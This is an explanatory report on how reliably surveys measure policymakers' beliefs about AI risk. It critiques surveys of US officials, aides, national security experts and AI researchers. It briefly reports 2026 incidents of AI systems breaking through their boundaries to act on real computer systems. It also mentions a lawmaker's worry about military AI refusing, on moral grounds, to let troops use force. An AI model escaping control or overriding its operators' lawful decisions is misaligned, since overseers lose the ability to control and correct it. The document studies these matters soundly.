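# How reliably can we measure what policymakers believe about AI risk?

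## What would it mean to measure a policymaker's belief about AI risk?

Surveys of policymakers about artificial intelligence (AI) are meant to measure what they think could go wrong with the technology and how much that concerns them. Policymakers here are legislators, regulators and government officials who take part in making policy. Researchers have often surveyed AI specialists and the general public on the subject, but rarely policymakers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, began its *AI Risk Barometer* project in 2025 because it saw little empirical research on how national security officials perceive advanced AI.

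"AI risk" covers several different harms, and survey writers usually name some version of the same five: misuse, accidents, job loss, disinformation and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a group using AI to design a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. An accident is unintended harm, as when a medical program misreads a scan. Disinformation is false or manipulative material that AI lets people produce cheaply and in bulk. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

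These categories overlap. A disinformation campaign is a form of misuse, for example, but a survey may list the two separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones separately from loss of human agency and autonomy, while a different researcher might group both under "loss of control". If respondents must pick their top three risks, a harm listed under two labels can rank lower because its votes are split.

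Lawmakers' concerns vary even more widely. An article on Rep. Dave Min's website, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), describes a roundtable that a US House subcommittee held that April. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI pornography using real people's likenesses, and another about military AI refusing on moral grounds to let troops use lethal force. Rep. Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". All of them could truthfully say in a survey that they are concerned about AI risk.

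### Why the beliefs matter

The standard argument for caring what officials believe comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examined how decision-makers form their picture of the world and how they commonly get it wrong. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, two of his former students, restate the core of the argument in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. They write that it is hard or impossible to explain what states do without referring to what their leaders believe. Their example is Britain in the 1930s, where Churchill and Chamberlain judged the same Germany differently. Churchill raised the alarm about German aggression soon after Hitler took power, while Chamberlain was not convinced until March 1939.

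Jervis (1968) proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, and that they do so more strongly when the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about AI is highly ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess, so a government can go wrong by acting too early or by waiting. If Jervis was right, an official's existing beliefs should strongly affect how they interpret this evidence.

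Jervis himself pointed to a limit here. Casler and Yarhi-Milo recount that, late in his career, he reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that one could not clearly infer that their individual differences played a large role in US foreign policy. A committee chair's fear of AI may likewise make little clear difference to policy if the party leadership they answer to does not share it.

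Measuring what officials believe is also different from measuring whether they are right. Researchers can sometimes check officials' perceptions against a known answer. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven paired surveys, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public, and found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. This comparison was possible because the public had been surveyed too. Nobody has a corresponding answer for the chance of losing control of AI. If one official puts it at 2% and another at 40%, a survey can record the disagreement but can't show which estimate is more accurate.

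Forecasters want data on policymakers' beliefs to help them predict policy. Someone estimating the chance that a country will license large AI models by 2029 can count bills and read party programmes, but those appear late in the process. If officials' views tend to shift a year before a bill appears, a good measure of those views would be an early sign. This depends on beliefs leading to action, which is an open question.

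### Who counts as a policymaker

Researchers differ widely on whom to count. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *Elite Experiments*, use "elite" only for core decision-makers, meaning people in top positions with significant influence over social and political change. *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, which pools the results of many experiments on public officials, includes all government officials, from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats.

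The choice of whom to count as a policymaker affects what a survey can find, because policymakers do different jobs. A head of government can sign a treaty. A committee chair can decide whether a bill gets a hearing, while a backbencher (a legislator who holds no office) mostly votes with the party. A regulator may know one industry thoroughly and have no view on the others. A town councillor may have to decide on planning permission for a data centre without ever having considered whether AI could escape human control.

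Suppose a researcher asks 10 ministers and 200 councillors for the probability of some AI disaster, and the ministers average 30% and the councillors 5%. The average across all 210 is about 6%. That figure is close to useless for predicting what the government will do about the disaster, because it counts every respondent equally even though ministers have more power than councillors.

Aides are the hardest case because their views plausibly matter, since they brief members and draft bills, but they differ from the people they work for. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of aides in the US Congress at 12,000 and their average age at 27. Researchers also can't rely on aides to know what voters think. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation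 in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged the opinions of their own members' constituents.

Two recent attempts to describe Congress show how much the results may depend on what is measured. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of aides in the CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic ones (57%). NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, by the journalist Anusha Mathur, sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. It classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive towards AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical.

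Staff may be less partisan than their bosses, but this comparison can't establish that. The aides answered a question about which level of government should regulate, while Mathur classified members by their general attitude, using their public statements and actions. Because both the people and the thing measured differ, any survey needs to label advisers and staff separately, and a researcher who wants to compare them with legislators has to ask both groups the same question.

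### Five things that pass for "belief"

Marit Holm is a fictional member of parliament whose district depends economically on its port. A researcher who wanted to know what she believes about loss of control over AI could ask her, or ask about her, at least five different questions.

| What the researcher measures | The question | Holm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it that people lose control of an AI system within ten years? | 20% |
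| Worry | How worried are you about this, from 0 to 10? | 2 |
| Priority | Where does it rank among ten issues before parliament? | Ninth |
| Policy support | Would you vote to license the largest AI models? | Yes |
| Public position | What has she said about it in public? | She called it one of the gravest dangers of the age |

Holm could give all these answers without being confused or dishonest. She took the 20% figure from a briefing she found convincing, but the risk has never worried her much. Hospital waiting times and the port matter more to her. She would vote for licensing because the dockworkers' union favours anything that might slow automation, and she made the speech at a party conference where everyone was making similar ones. A newspaper could use her answers to report that legislators fear losing control of AI or that they hardly think about it, and could cite a figure for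 either claim.

Studies differ on how closely worry follows judgements of risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, noted that researchers sometimes measure how people perceive a risk by asking about worry and sometimes by asking about the risk directly. Questions about worry tend to bring out an emotional reaction and direct questions a more intellectual judgement, and in his data the two correlated only weakly. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* found a closer link when it surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts about a range of risks. Worry largely explained why some people wanted more action than others, and judgements of probability had a large effect on worry.

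Neither group consisted of policymakers, so it is hard to say which result would hold for Holm. But even in the second result, worry is more closely related to wanting action than estimated probability is. A survey that asks only for a percentage therefore misses worry, which seems to be what leads people to want action.

Agreeing that AI risk should be a priority is weaker than ranking it above other issues. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with roughly 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later. But a respondent can agree that AI, pandemics and road safety should all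 be priorities without choosing among them. Holm would agree with the statement and still rank AI risk ninth out of ten issues. One of her colleagues might put the probability of catastrophe at only 1% and rank the issue first, on the grounds that even a 1% chance is intolerable.

Support for a policy has causes other than beliefs about AI risk, as the dockworkers show. Some researchers account for this by measuring the two separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of the general public, measures perceived risk separately from support for slowing AI development or banning advanced AI, then tests how well perceived risk predicts that support.

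At the April roundtable, Dave Min said that without proper thought about AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands", and Mathur classified his public position as "critical". When she wrote to ask whether he agreed with the classification, he sent back a statement that began with "tremendous innovation that is exciting" and went on to the challenges, so she moved him to "mixed". About a dozen Democrats left the "critical" column after she wrote to members' offices. The second statements may have been closer to what these members think, or to what their communications staff were comfortable with. The public record alone doesn't show which, and that is the main reason for wanting a confidential survey.

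### Reliability, validity and where error gets in

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated on something that has not changed, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. A car's fuel gauge is unreliable if the needle swings between a quarter and three quarters while the car is parked. If the needle is stuck at half, the gauge is perfectly reliable but not valid, because the reading stays the same however much fuel is in the tank.

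Survey answers fail in both ways. If Holm says 20% this week and 60% three weeks later, with no news in between, the question has poor reliability for her. If she says 5% every time because 5% is her party's line, reliability is excellent and validity is poor. A simple piece of notation helps. Write the answer a respondent gives as

*x = t + b + e*

where *t* is what the person actually believes, *b* is a bias that pushes everyone the same way, and *e* is random noise that differs from one answer to the next. Averaging shrinks the noise. If *e* typically amounts to 20 percentage points, the average of 100 independent answers carries noise of about 20 divided by the square root of 100, or 2 points. Averaging does nothing to the bias. A *b* of 10 points is still 10 points with ten thousand respondents, so a large sample is no cure for a leading question.

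Checking reliability requires a belief to stay the same between two interviews, and views on AI may be changing. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes how concern that developers were losing control of their most capable models grew after a run of cyber incidents that year. A legislator who gave different answers in May and September may have answered carelessly, or may have changed their mind because of the news.

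The other complication is that *t* may not exist. Jervis (1988) warned historians in *War and Misperception* that it is hard to separate a statesman's true beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds. He added that some statesmen start with no well-defined view and later develop one to match what they have done. Surveys can have a similar problem, because someone who has never thought about loss of control can still enter a number.

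Error can enter a survey at six points:

- The sampling frame, which is the list of people from which the researcher draws respondents. A list of sitting legislators and a list of the researcher's professional contacts will produce different surveys.
- Nonresponse. People who answer may differ from people who don't, and the difference is an error if it touches the matter being measured. Elite populations are small by definition, as Vis and Stolwijk (2020) point out in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, so researchers struggle to get enough answers, and a few refusals can remove most of a group.
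- Wording, including the order of the questions and the list of possible answers.
- Candour. An official facing a sensitive question "may simply give the politically-correct answer", in the words of Dietrich and colleagues.
- Translation. German has one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so a question about "AI safety" may reach a German official as a question about hackers.
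- Analysis. Say 100 officials answer, 30 put the chance of a disaster above 10%, 30 put it at 10% or below and 40 tick "unsure". An analyst who keeps the unsure in the total reports that 30% see a serious chance. One who drops them reports 50%, from the same forms.

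## Which surveys have asked policymakers about AI, and what did they find?

Researchers have surveyed American local officials about AI at least three times since 2020. Others have surveyed state legislators, congressional aides and national security professionals. The surveys of local officials have the best samples, but their questions are mostly about everyday matters such as surveillance, jobs and privacy. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey that covers catastrophic risk in the most depth, but it recruited respondents through professional contacts.

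### Local officials

All three surveys of local officials used CivicPulse, an American non-profit that polls local and state officials for academic research. CivicPulse keeps a list of officials whose contact details are public, updates it every year and draws random samples from it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2021) published the first of the three surveys in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*. In October 2020 they collected answers from 690 local officials, 555 of whom finished the questionnaire, and weighted the results to match local officials nationally. The average respondent was between 55 and 60 years old. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT's release and asked about eleven specific uses of AI, including self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, disaster planning and military force.

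Opinions varied widely by use. Net support (the share in favour minus the share against) was 45 points for planning for natural disasters, 38 for surveillance of military targets, 20 for tracking criminal suspects and 18 for responding to emergency calls. It was minus 32 for decisions about prison sentences, minus 27 for monitoring the general population and minus 25 for choosing and promoting local officials, which would affect the respondents themselves. Net support for using AI in military force was minus 12, which is 50 points below military surveillance, a difference that a single question about "military AI" would have hidden.

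Horowitz and Kahn report an average of 3.14 for self-driving vehicles, on a scale they describe as running from 1 for "strongly support" to 5 for "strongly oppose". On that scale 3.14 is slightly negative, but they interpret it as slightly positive. Their other results only make sense if 5 meant support, so they probably described the scale backwards. Either way, the average is close to the midpoint of 3, as is the average for surgery, 2.96.

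Officials also said whether they would ride in a self-driving car. About half were as willing to ride in one as to support the technology, 39% supported it more strongly than they would use it, and 10% were more willing to use it than to support it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that willingness to ride may reveal officials' real attitude, which the policy answer overstates, or that officials may try to keep an open mind as regulators about a machine they would not personally trust. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and a forecaster would draw quite different conclusions from each.

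Officials who already used AI were more favourable. On an index of self-reported use from 0 to 3, each one-point increase was associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving vehicles on the five-point scale. This correlation may arise because people who like new technology are quicker to use it. The survey offers limited evidence on beliefs about AI risk because it covers worries about privacy, algorithmic bias, and safety in vehicles and surgery, all measured before most officials had used a chatbot.

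*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider set of questions. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. 524 officials completed the first wave, from 1 April to 29 May 2022, and 504 completed the second, from 9 May to 20 June 2023. The main questions were the same in both waves, and ChatGPT came out between them, in November 2022.

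The share who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Agreement rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 6 points between two random samples of about 500, so it can't explain an 18-point rise. A change in the party mix can't explain it either, because the second sample was slightly more Republican than the first (59% against 55%), which should have lowered support. The larger rise among Republicans is less certain, since the difference between the parties' trends was not statistically significant. The two waves questioned different people, so the data can't show which officials changed their minds. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

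Here is what officials in the two waves combined expected AI to do between 2025 and 2050:

| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Worse data security | 64% |
| More innovation in the US | 62% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Higher probability of a war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Better local transport and infrastructure | 51% |

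The questionnaire had 17 such items. None mentioned loss of control or the use of AI to build weapons, although the item on great-power war comes close to a catastrophic risk. The survey therefore provides a lot of evidence about officials' expectations for society, but almost none about their views on the dangers that dominate debates among AI safety researchers.

Large majorities favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk (76%) and regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). Only universal basic income met strong opposition, with 58% against. To keep the questionnaire short, Hatz and colleagues showed each official five of the 15 policy items, so each of these percentages is based on roughly 320 to 350 answers rather than all 1,028. Most officials (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions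 about AI in the next few years, so most did not expect to have to act on the views they gave about federal policy.

Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' expectations about AI's effects after ChatGPT on any of 17 items, and conclude that expectations do not seem to have shifted. That conclusion looks too strong given their full regression tables. In 2023 officials were more pessimistic about jobs, incomes, quality of life, the US economy, democracy and misinformation, by between 0.27 and 0.31 points on a five-point scale. (These estimates are for Democrats, the baseline group in the model, and those for Republicans differ little.) Each of the six shifts would be significant if tested alone, but none remained significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. That correction is reasonable, but it makes real changes easier to miss.

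Answers to a separate question about AI's overall effect up to 2100 also changed. In 2022, 37% of respondents expected the effect to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. The survey also used this question to measure the outcome of an experiment, so what respondents read beforehand may have affected their answers. Officials probably did become more pessimistic, but the survey was too small to show which items accounted for the change.

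Some of the published percentages disagree with each other. The preprint of the paper opens with a summary whose figures do not always match those later in the same document:

| Item | In the preprint's summary | Later in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Supported regulation in 2022 | 56% | 56% in the results, 55% in the conclusion |
| Expect worse mental health | 63% | 49% |
| Do not feel adequately informed to decide on AI | 52% | 54% |
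| Think their government likely to make AI decisions soon | 30% | 34% |
| Effect of AI on local inequality | 38% expect an increase | 38% expect a decrease, as worded |

The paper's tables can't be used to resolve these differences, because they cover only the make-up of the sample and the regressions. The percentages appear only in charts and text. According to the summary, 55% expect worse physical health and 25% expect better, while the results section has 26% giving a neutral answer. These add up to 106%, so at least one figure is wrong or uses a different base. The error on inequality seems to be in the results section, since Hatz and colleagues write elsewhere that most officials expect AI to worsen inequality.

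Hatz and colleagues write that the regulation question offered no "I don't know" option, yet report that 19% gave that answer. Those officials may have ticked the neutral box instead. The journal version keeps the numbers from the results section and drops the summary, so 49%, 54% and 34% are the better figures to quote. The reported rise in support for regulation differs by at most a point between the places it appears.

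### State legislators

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of state legislators conducted between the two surveys of local officials described above. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, they emailed 7,355 state legislators, which was all of them by their count. They received responses from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, or about 2%. The article appeared in January 2026, four years after the survey.

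Jacobson and colleagues sometimes call the respondents legislators and sometimes legislative offices, so aides may have filled in some of the forms. The sample resembles the population in its share of women, its split between upper and lower chambers, and its average time in office. It overrepresents Republicans, who made up 65% of the sample and 54% of all state legislators, and underrepresents Democrats, who made up 33% of the sample and 45% of all state legislators.

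Asked whether to start regulating AI immediately or wait, 65% of legislators preferred to start immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Given a choice between a statement stressing AI's benefits for innovation and one calling its social and ethical risks "a major concern", 73% chose the second, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Almost all (96%) supported the careful management of AI, but this is of little use to a forecaster because it is hard to imagine a politician opposing it.

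The parties disagreed more about how governments should regulate. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building the government's own expertise in AI. When legislators ranked the groups they would listen to on AI, Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics second for advice on ethical and social issues.

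These party comparisons involve few people. A third of the 129 offices, about 43, were Democratic, so 67% of Democrats is roughly 29 replies. Differences as large as 29 or 31 points are probably real, but the smaller ones could easily disappear in a second sample.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied votes, testimony and floor speeches on four AI regulations that passed in three states between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a 2019 bill on algorithms that help judges decide on pretrial release originally aimed to address both racial bias and secrecy. Opponents disputed that there was a bias problem, and the sponsor focused on transparency instead. The legislature dropped the requirement that the tools be shown to be free of bias and passed the rest unanimously.

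Illinois's 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews had support from both parties, but some Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that added a duty to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after a fight between insurers and civil rights groups. A year later, the legislature passed limits on facial recognition with more Republican support, after all six academics who gave evidence had backed the bill.

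The case studies help explain the survey. Legislators agreed about "social and ethical risks" in general, but the parties tended to divide when a bill spelled out a risk, especially racial discrimination. Answers to the general question are therefore a poor guide to votes on specific bills. However, Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases leave out the disagreements that killed a bill. The survey was also anonymous enough, and covered enough states, that nobody can match its answers to the votes in Idaho, Illinois or Colorado.

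### Congress and its staff

The available polls of the US Congress mostly reach aides. CNCT polls congressional staff on many subjects, including AI, in its Capitol Pulse survey. HillFaith reports that 57% of respondents wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, 37% wanted only federal regulation, 3% wanted regulation by the states alone, and 3% wanted regulation by presidential order. Support for a mix was highest among Republican women, at 77%.

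HillFaith doesn't report how many aides answered or how Capitol Pulse reached them. In February 2026, the Institute for Family Studies repeated HillFaith's result as a rare glimpse of what aides think. The 77% figure for Republican women could be based on 100 people or on 13, so it is best ignored.

A second item in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* series shows how much the missing details matter. It reports that 86% of aides think government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. HillFaith got this figure by averaging 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, which is right only if the two groups were the same size. The results by age show that they were not. The figure was 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones. Assuming that nearly all respondents gave both their age and their party, the overall share must be at least 88%, which would require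 about 58% or more of them to work for Democrats. The respondents therefore probably leaned clearly Democratic, which readers could not tell from the headline.

Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, regularly polls senior congressional staff. The Washington Times (2021) described the respondents as chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, while 48% expected the farm bill to pass and 43% expected protections for children online. In an earlier edition, from May 2024 or before, 13% expected Congress to regulate AI that year.

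The two results look almost identical, but Democratic aides were more optimistic than Republican aides in the earlier poll, by 16% to 11%, while Republican aides were more optimistic by 2026, by 18% to 5%. The wording had changed from "AI regulation" to "federal AI framework", and by early 2026 President Trump was pushing for a federal measure that would displace most other regulators, so aides in the two polls may well have had different laws in mind.

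Questions like Punchbowl's are about Congress, not AI. An aide who fears AI and one who has no interest in it could both answer that a federal framework is unlikely to pass. This is arguably an advantage for forecasting legislation, since senior aides know a lot about how their bosses will vote, and forecasters can check the answers when the session ends.

The consultancy Penta has surveyed federal policymakers as well as senior staff in Congress and the administration. In that survey, described in *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), AI was by a wide margin the area respondents most often named as needing more federal regulation. Penta calls the research proprietary and cites it to explain why AI was worth examining with a new model of how the next Congress will approach particular issues. Together, these polls suggest that many people in Washington want the federal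 government to regulate AI but that few aides expect Congress to do so soon. The polls had different respondents, however, so only a survey that asked both questions could confirm that the same people hold both views.

### National security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these surveys, conducted for the *AI Risk Barometer* project. The survey collected answers from 111 people, 16 in interviews and the rest online, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents could claim a $150 honorarium. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in expert predictions, helped to design it.

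The project's partners included the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its funders do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the questions suggests otherwise. But skeptical readers will ask about the partnership, and a partner with no position on AI would have been easier to defend.

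Of the 111 respondents, 87% had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and National Security Council staff. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. The sample includes current and former officials and some academics and private-sector experts, so only part of it consists of policymakers in the strict sense.

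Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call their respondents "one of the best barometers" of opinion about advanced AI in the national security community. In their methods chapter, they describe the respondents as a convenience sample, recruited through professional networks and then through respondents' own suggestions. They sent 350 invitations, and they acknowledge that the method may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

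It is hard to reconcile calling the survey a barometer with using a convenience sample, whose results depend heavily on whose contacts the researchers used. In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample doesn't remove bias in recruitment. The survey is best read as a careful record of what 111 well-connected specialists think, and it may be the best such record available for this group, but it can't show what the typical Pentagon official thinks.

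Respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, such as with biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72% of them, and automated disinformation for 51%. Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each chosen by 39%. Adversarial misuse probably ranked first partly because the category is very broad, so biological weapons and cyberattacks did not split the votes. The researchers showed everyone the options in the same order, which they admit could have favoured some of them.

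Respondents then chose from a list of red lines, meaning things that AI should never do or that people should never use it for:

| Proposed red line | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No AI starting military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
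| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The survey's most solid finding is the 96% agreement on nuclear weapons, because even a strongly skewed sample would be unlikely to produce that figure from a divided profession. Support for the two least-supported red lines, at 52% and 56%, is less certain, since a modest tilt in recruitment could decide whether either has a majority. Some respondents may also have left a box unticked because they thought the red line was impractical or too vague, rather than because they opposed it.

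On the trade-off between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed, and 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation with China. Respondents most often named speed of response as a gap in defences against AI threats (59%). They also estimated probabilities and dates, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%.

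The report gives slightly different figures in two passages. The share of respondents who consider testing and evaluation effective against catastrophic risk is 79% in one and 74% in the other. For technical safeguards, the figures are 74% and 69%. Leaving out respondents who were unsure would produce gaps of about this size, so the passages may use different denominators.

A more serious problem concerns a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its limits in cyberspace. In their discussion of key findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that 48% of respondents said it "depends entirely on implementation". They do not mention there that the question belonged to an optional cybersecurity section that only 42 people answered, so 48% is about 20 people.

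The survey closed on 15 July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a security incident that had occurred while it was evaluating a model, and over the following weeks reports emerged of AI systems breaking through their boundaries and acting on real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss these incidents alongside their results, but respondents had answered before any of them became public. By the time the report came out in September, the answers may have understated respondents' concern.

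### Who is missing

The table compares the main surveys. The Capitol Pulse row shows what can be known about a poll whose sample nobody has published.

| Survey | Who answered | Recruitment | Dates | Number | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | US local officials | CivicPulse sample, weighted | October 2020 | 690 | Net support for AI from +45 (disaster planning) to −32 (prison sentences) |
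| Jacobson and colleagues | US state legislators' offices | Email to 7,355 legislators | From December 2021 | 129 | 65% would start regulating now |
| Hatz and colleagues, first wave | US local elected officials | Random sample from CivicPulse | April–May 2022 | 524 | 56% support regulation |
| Hatz and colleagues, second wave | US local elected officials | New random sample from CivicPulse | May–June 2023 | 504 | 74% support regulation |
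| Capitol Pulse, as reported by HillFaith | US congressional aides | Not given | By February 2026 | Not given | 57% want federal and state rules |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security professionals | Contacts and referrals, 350 invited | April–July 2026 | 111 | 72% put adversarial misuse in their top three threats |

Every survey in the table is American. Outside the United States, YouGov polled British members of parliament about AI for Appraise in 2023. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2021 that researchers should next survey US federal and state officials and local officials in other countries. In 2025, Hatz and colleagues similarly called for surveys of state policymakers and federal agencies, and for comparisons with the European Union and Asia. Researchers have since published results from 129 state legislators' offices and 111 national security professionals.

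No survey in the table covers ministers, or officials in Brussels, Beijing, Delhi or Tokyo. None reports separately on regulators, who would have to write and enforce detailed AI rules. A forecaster therefore can't learn from these six samples how the officials applying the EU's AI Act see the risks. Surveys of these groups may exist, since governments and consultancies keep much of their polling private.

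These surveys also don't report separate results for members of the US Congress. Penta's poll combines policymakers with senior staff, while Capitol Pulse and Punchbowl survey aides. Of the groups in the table, only the 111 national security professionals estimated the chance of AI escaping human control. Getting published estimates from elected officials would require a new survey.

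## Can surveys of AI experts or the public stand in for policymakers?

Until someone runs that survey, forecasters who want a number have to use one from surveys of people who are easier to reach, usually AI researchers or voters. This works if those people have similar views to policymakers, or differ from them by an amount we can estimate. It also requires reliable figures for the people surveyed, and four surveys of AI experts have produced headlines that seem to contradict each other.

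### Four surveys of AI experts

In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, for which the researchers emailed everyone they could find who had published the year before in six leading AI venues. About 18,500 emails arrived and 2,778 people (15%) answered. Each respondent could claim $50.

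The researchers gave different random groups different versions of the extinction question. All three versions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
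| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Respondents also gave extinction from losing control of AI (second row) a higher probability than extinction from AI in general, which can't be right because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

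Answers about timing depended far more on wording. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the year was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, and the questions differed in other ways too. For the task question, half the respondents named a year for a given probability and half gave a probability for a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

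In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also extrapolated from respondents' estimates of how far their own fields had come, and got 19 years.

AI researchers work with numbers and know the subject. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Most officials are probably closer to the graduates than to the AI researchers in this respect.

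Critics think the survey's sponsor and sample also push its risk estimates up. AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to answer after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did answer but later regretted it, because the extinction questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts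 had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried enthusiasts can't be the source of the figure.

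This does less to answer Dietterich, since people who find the questions misguided may never start the survey. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were, and all of them would have answered zero, they would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, where Grace reports that the answer is still 5%. Selection bias would have to be considerably worse than this to change the headline median, so the wording seems the more serious problem.

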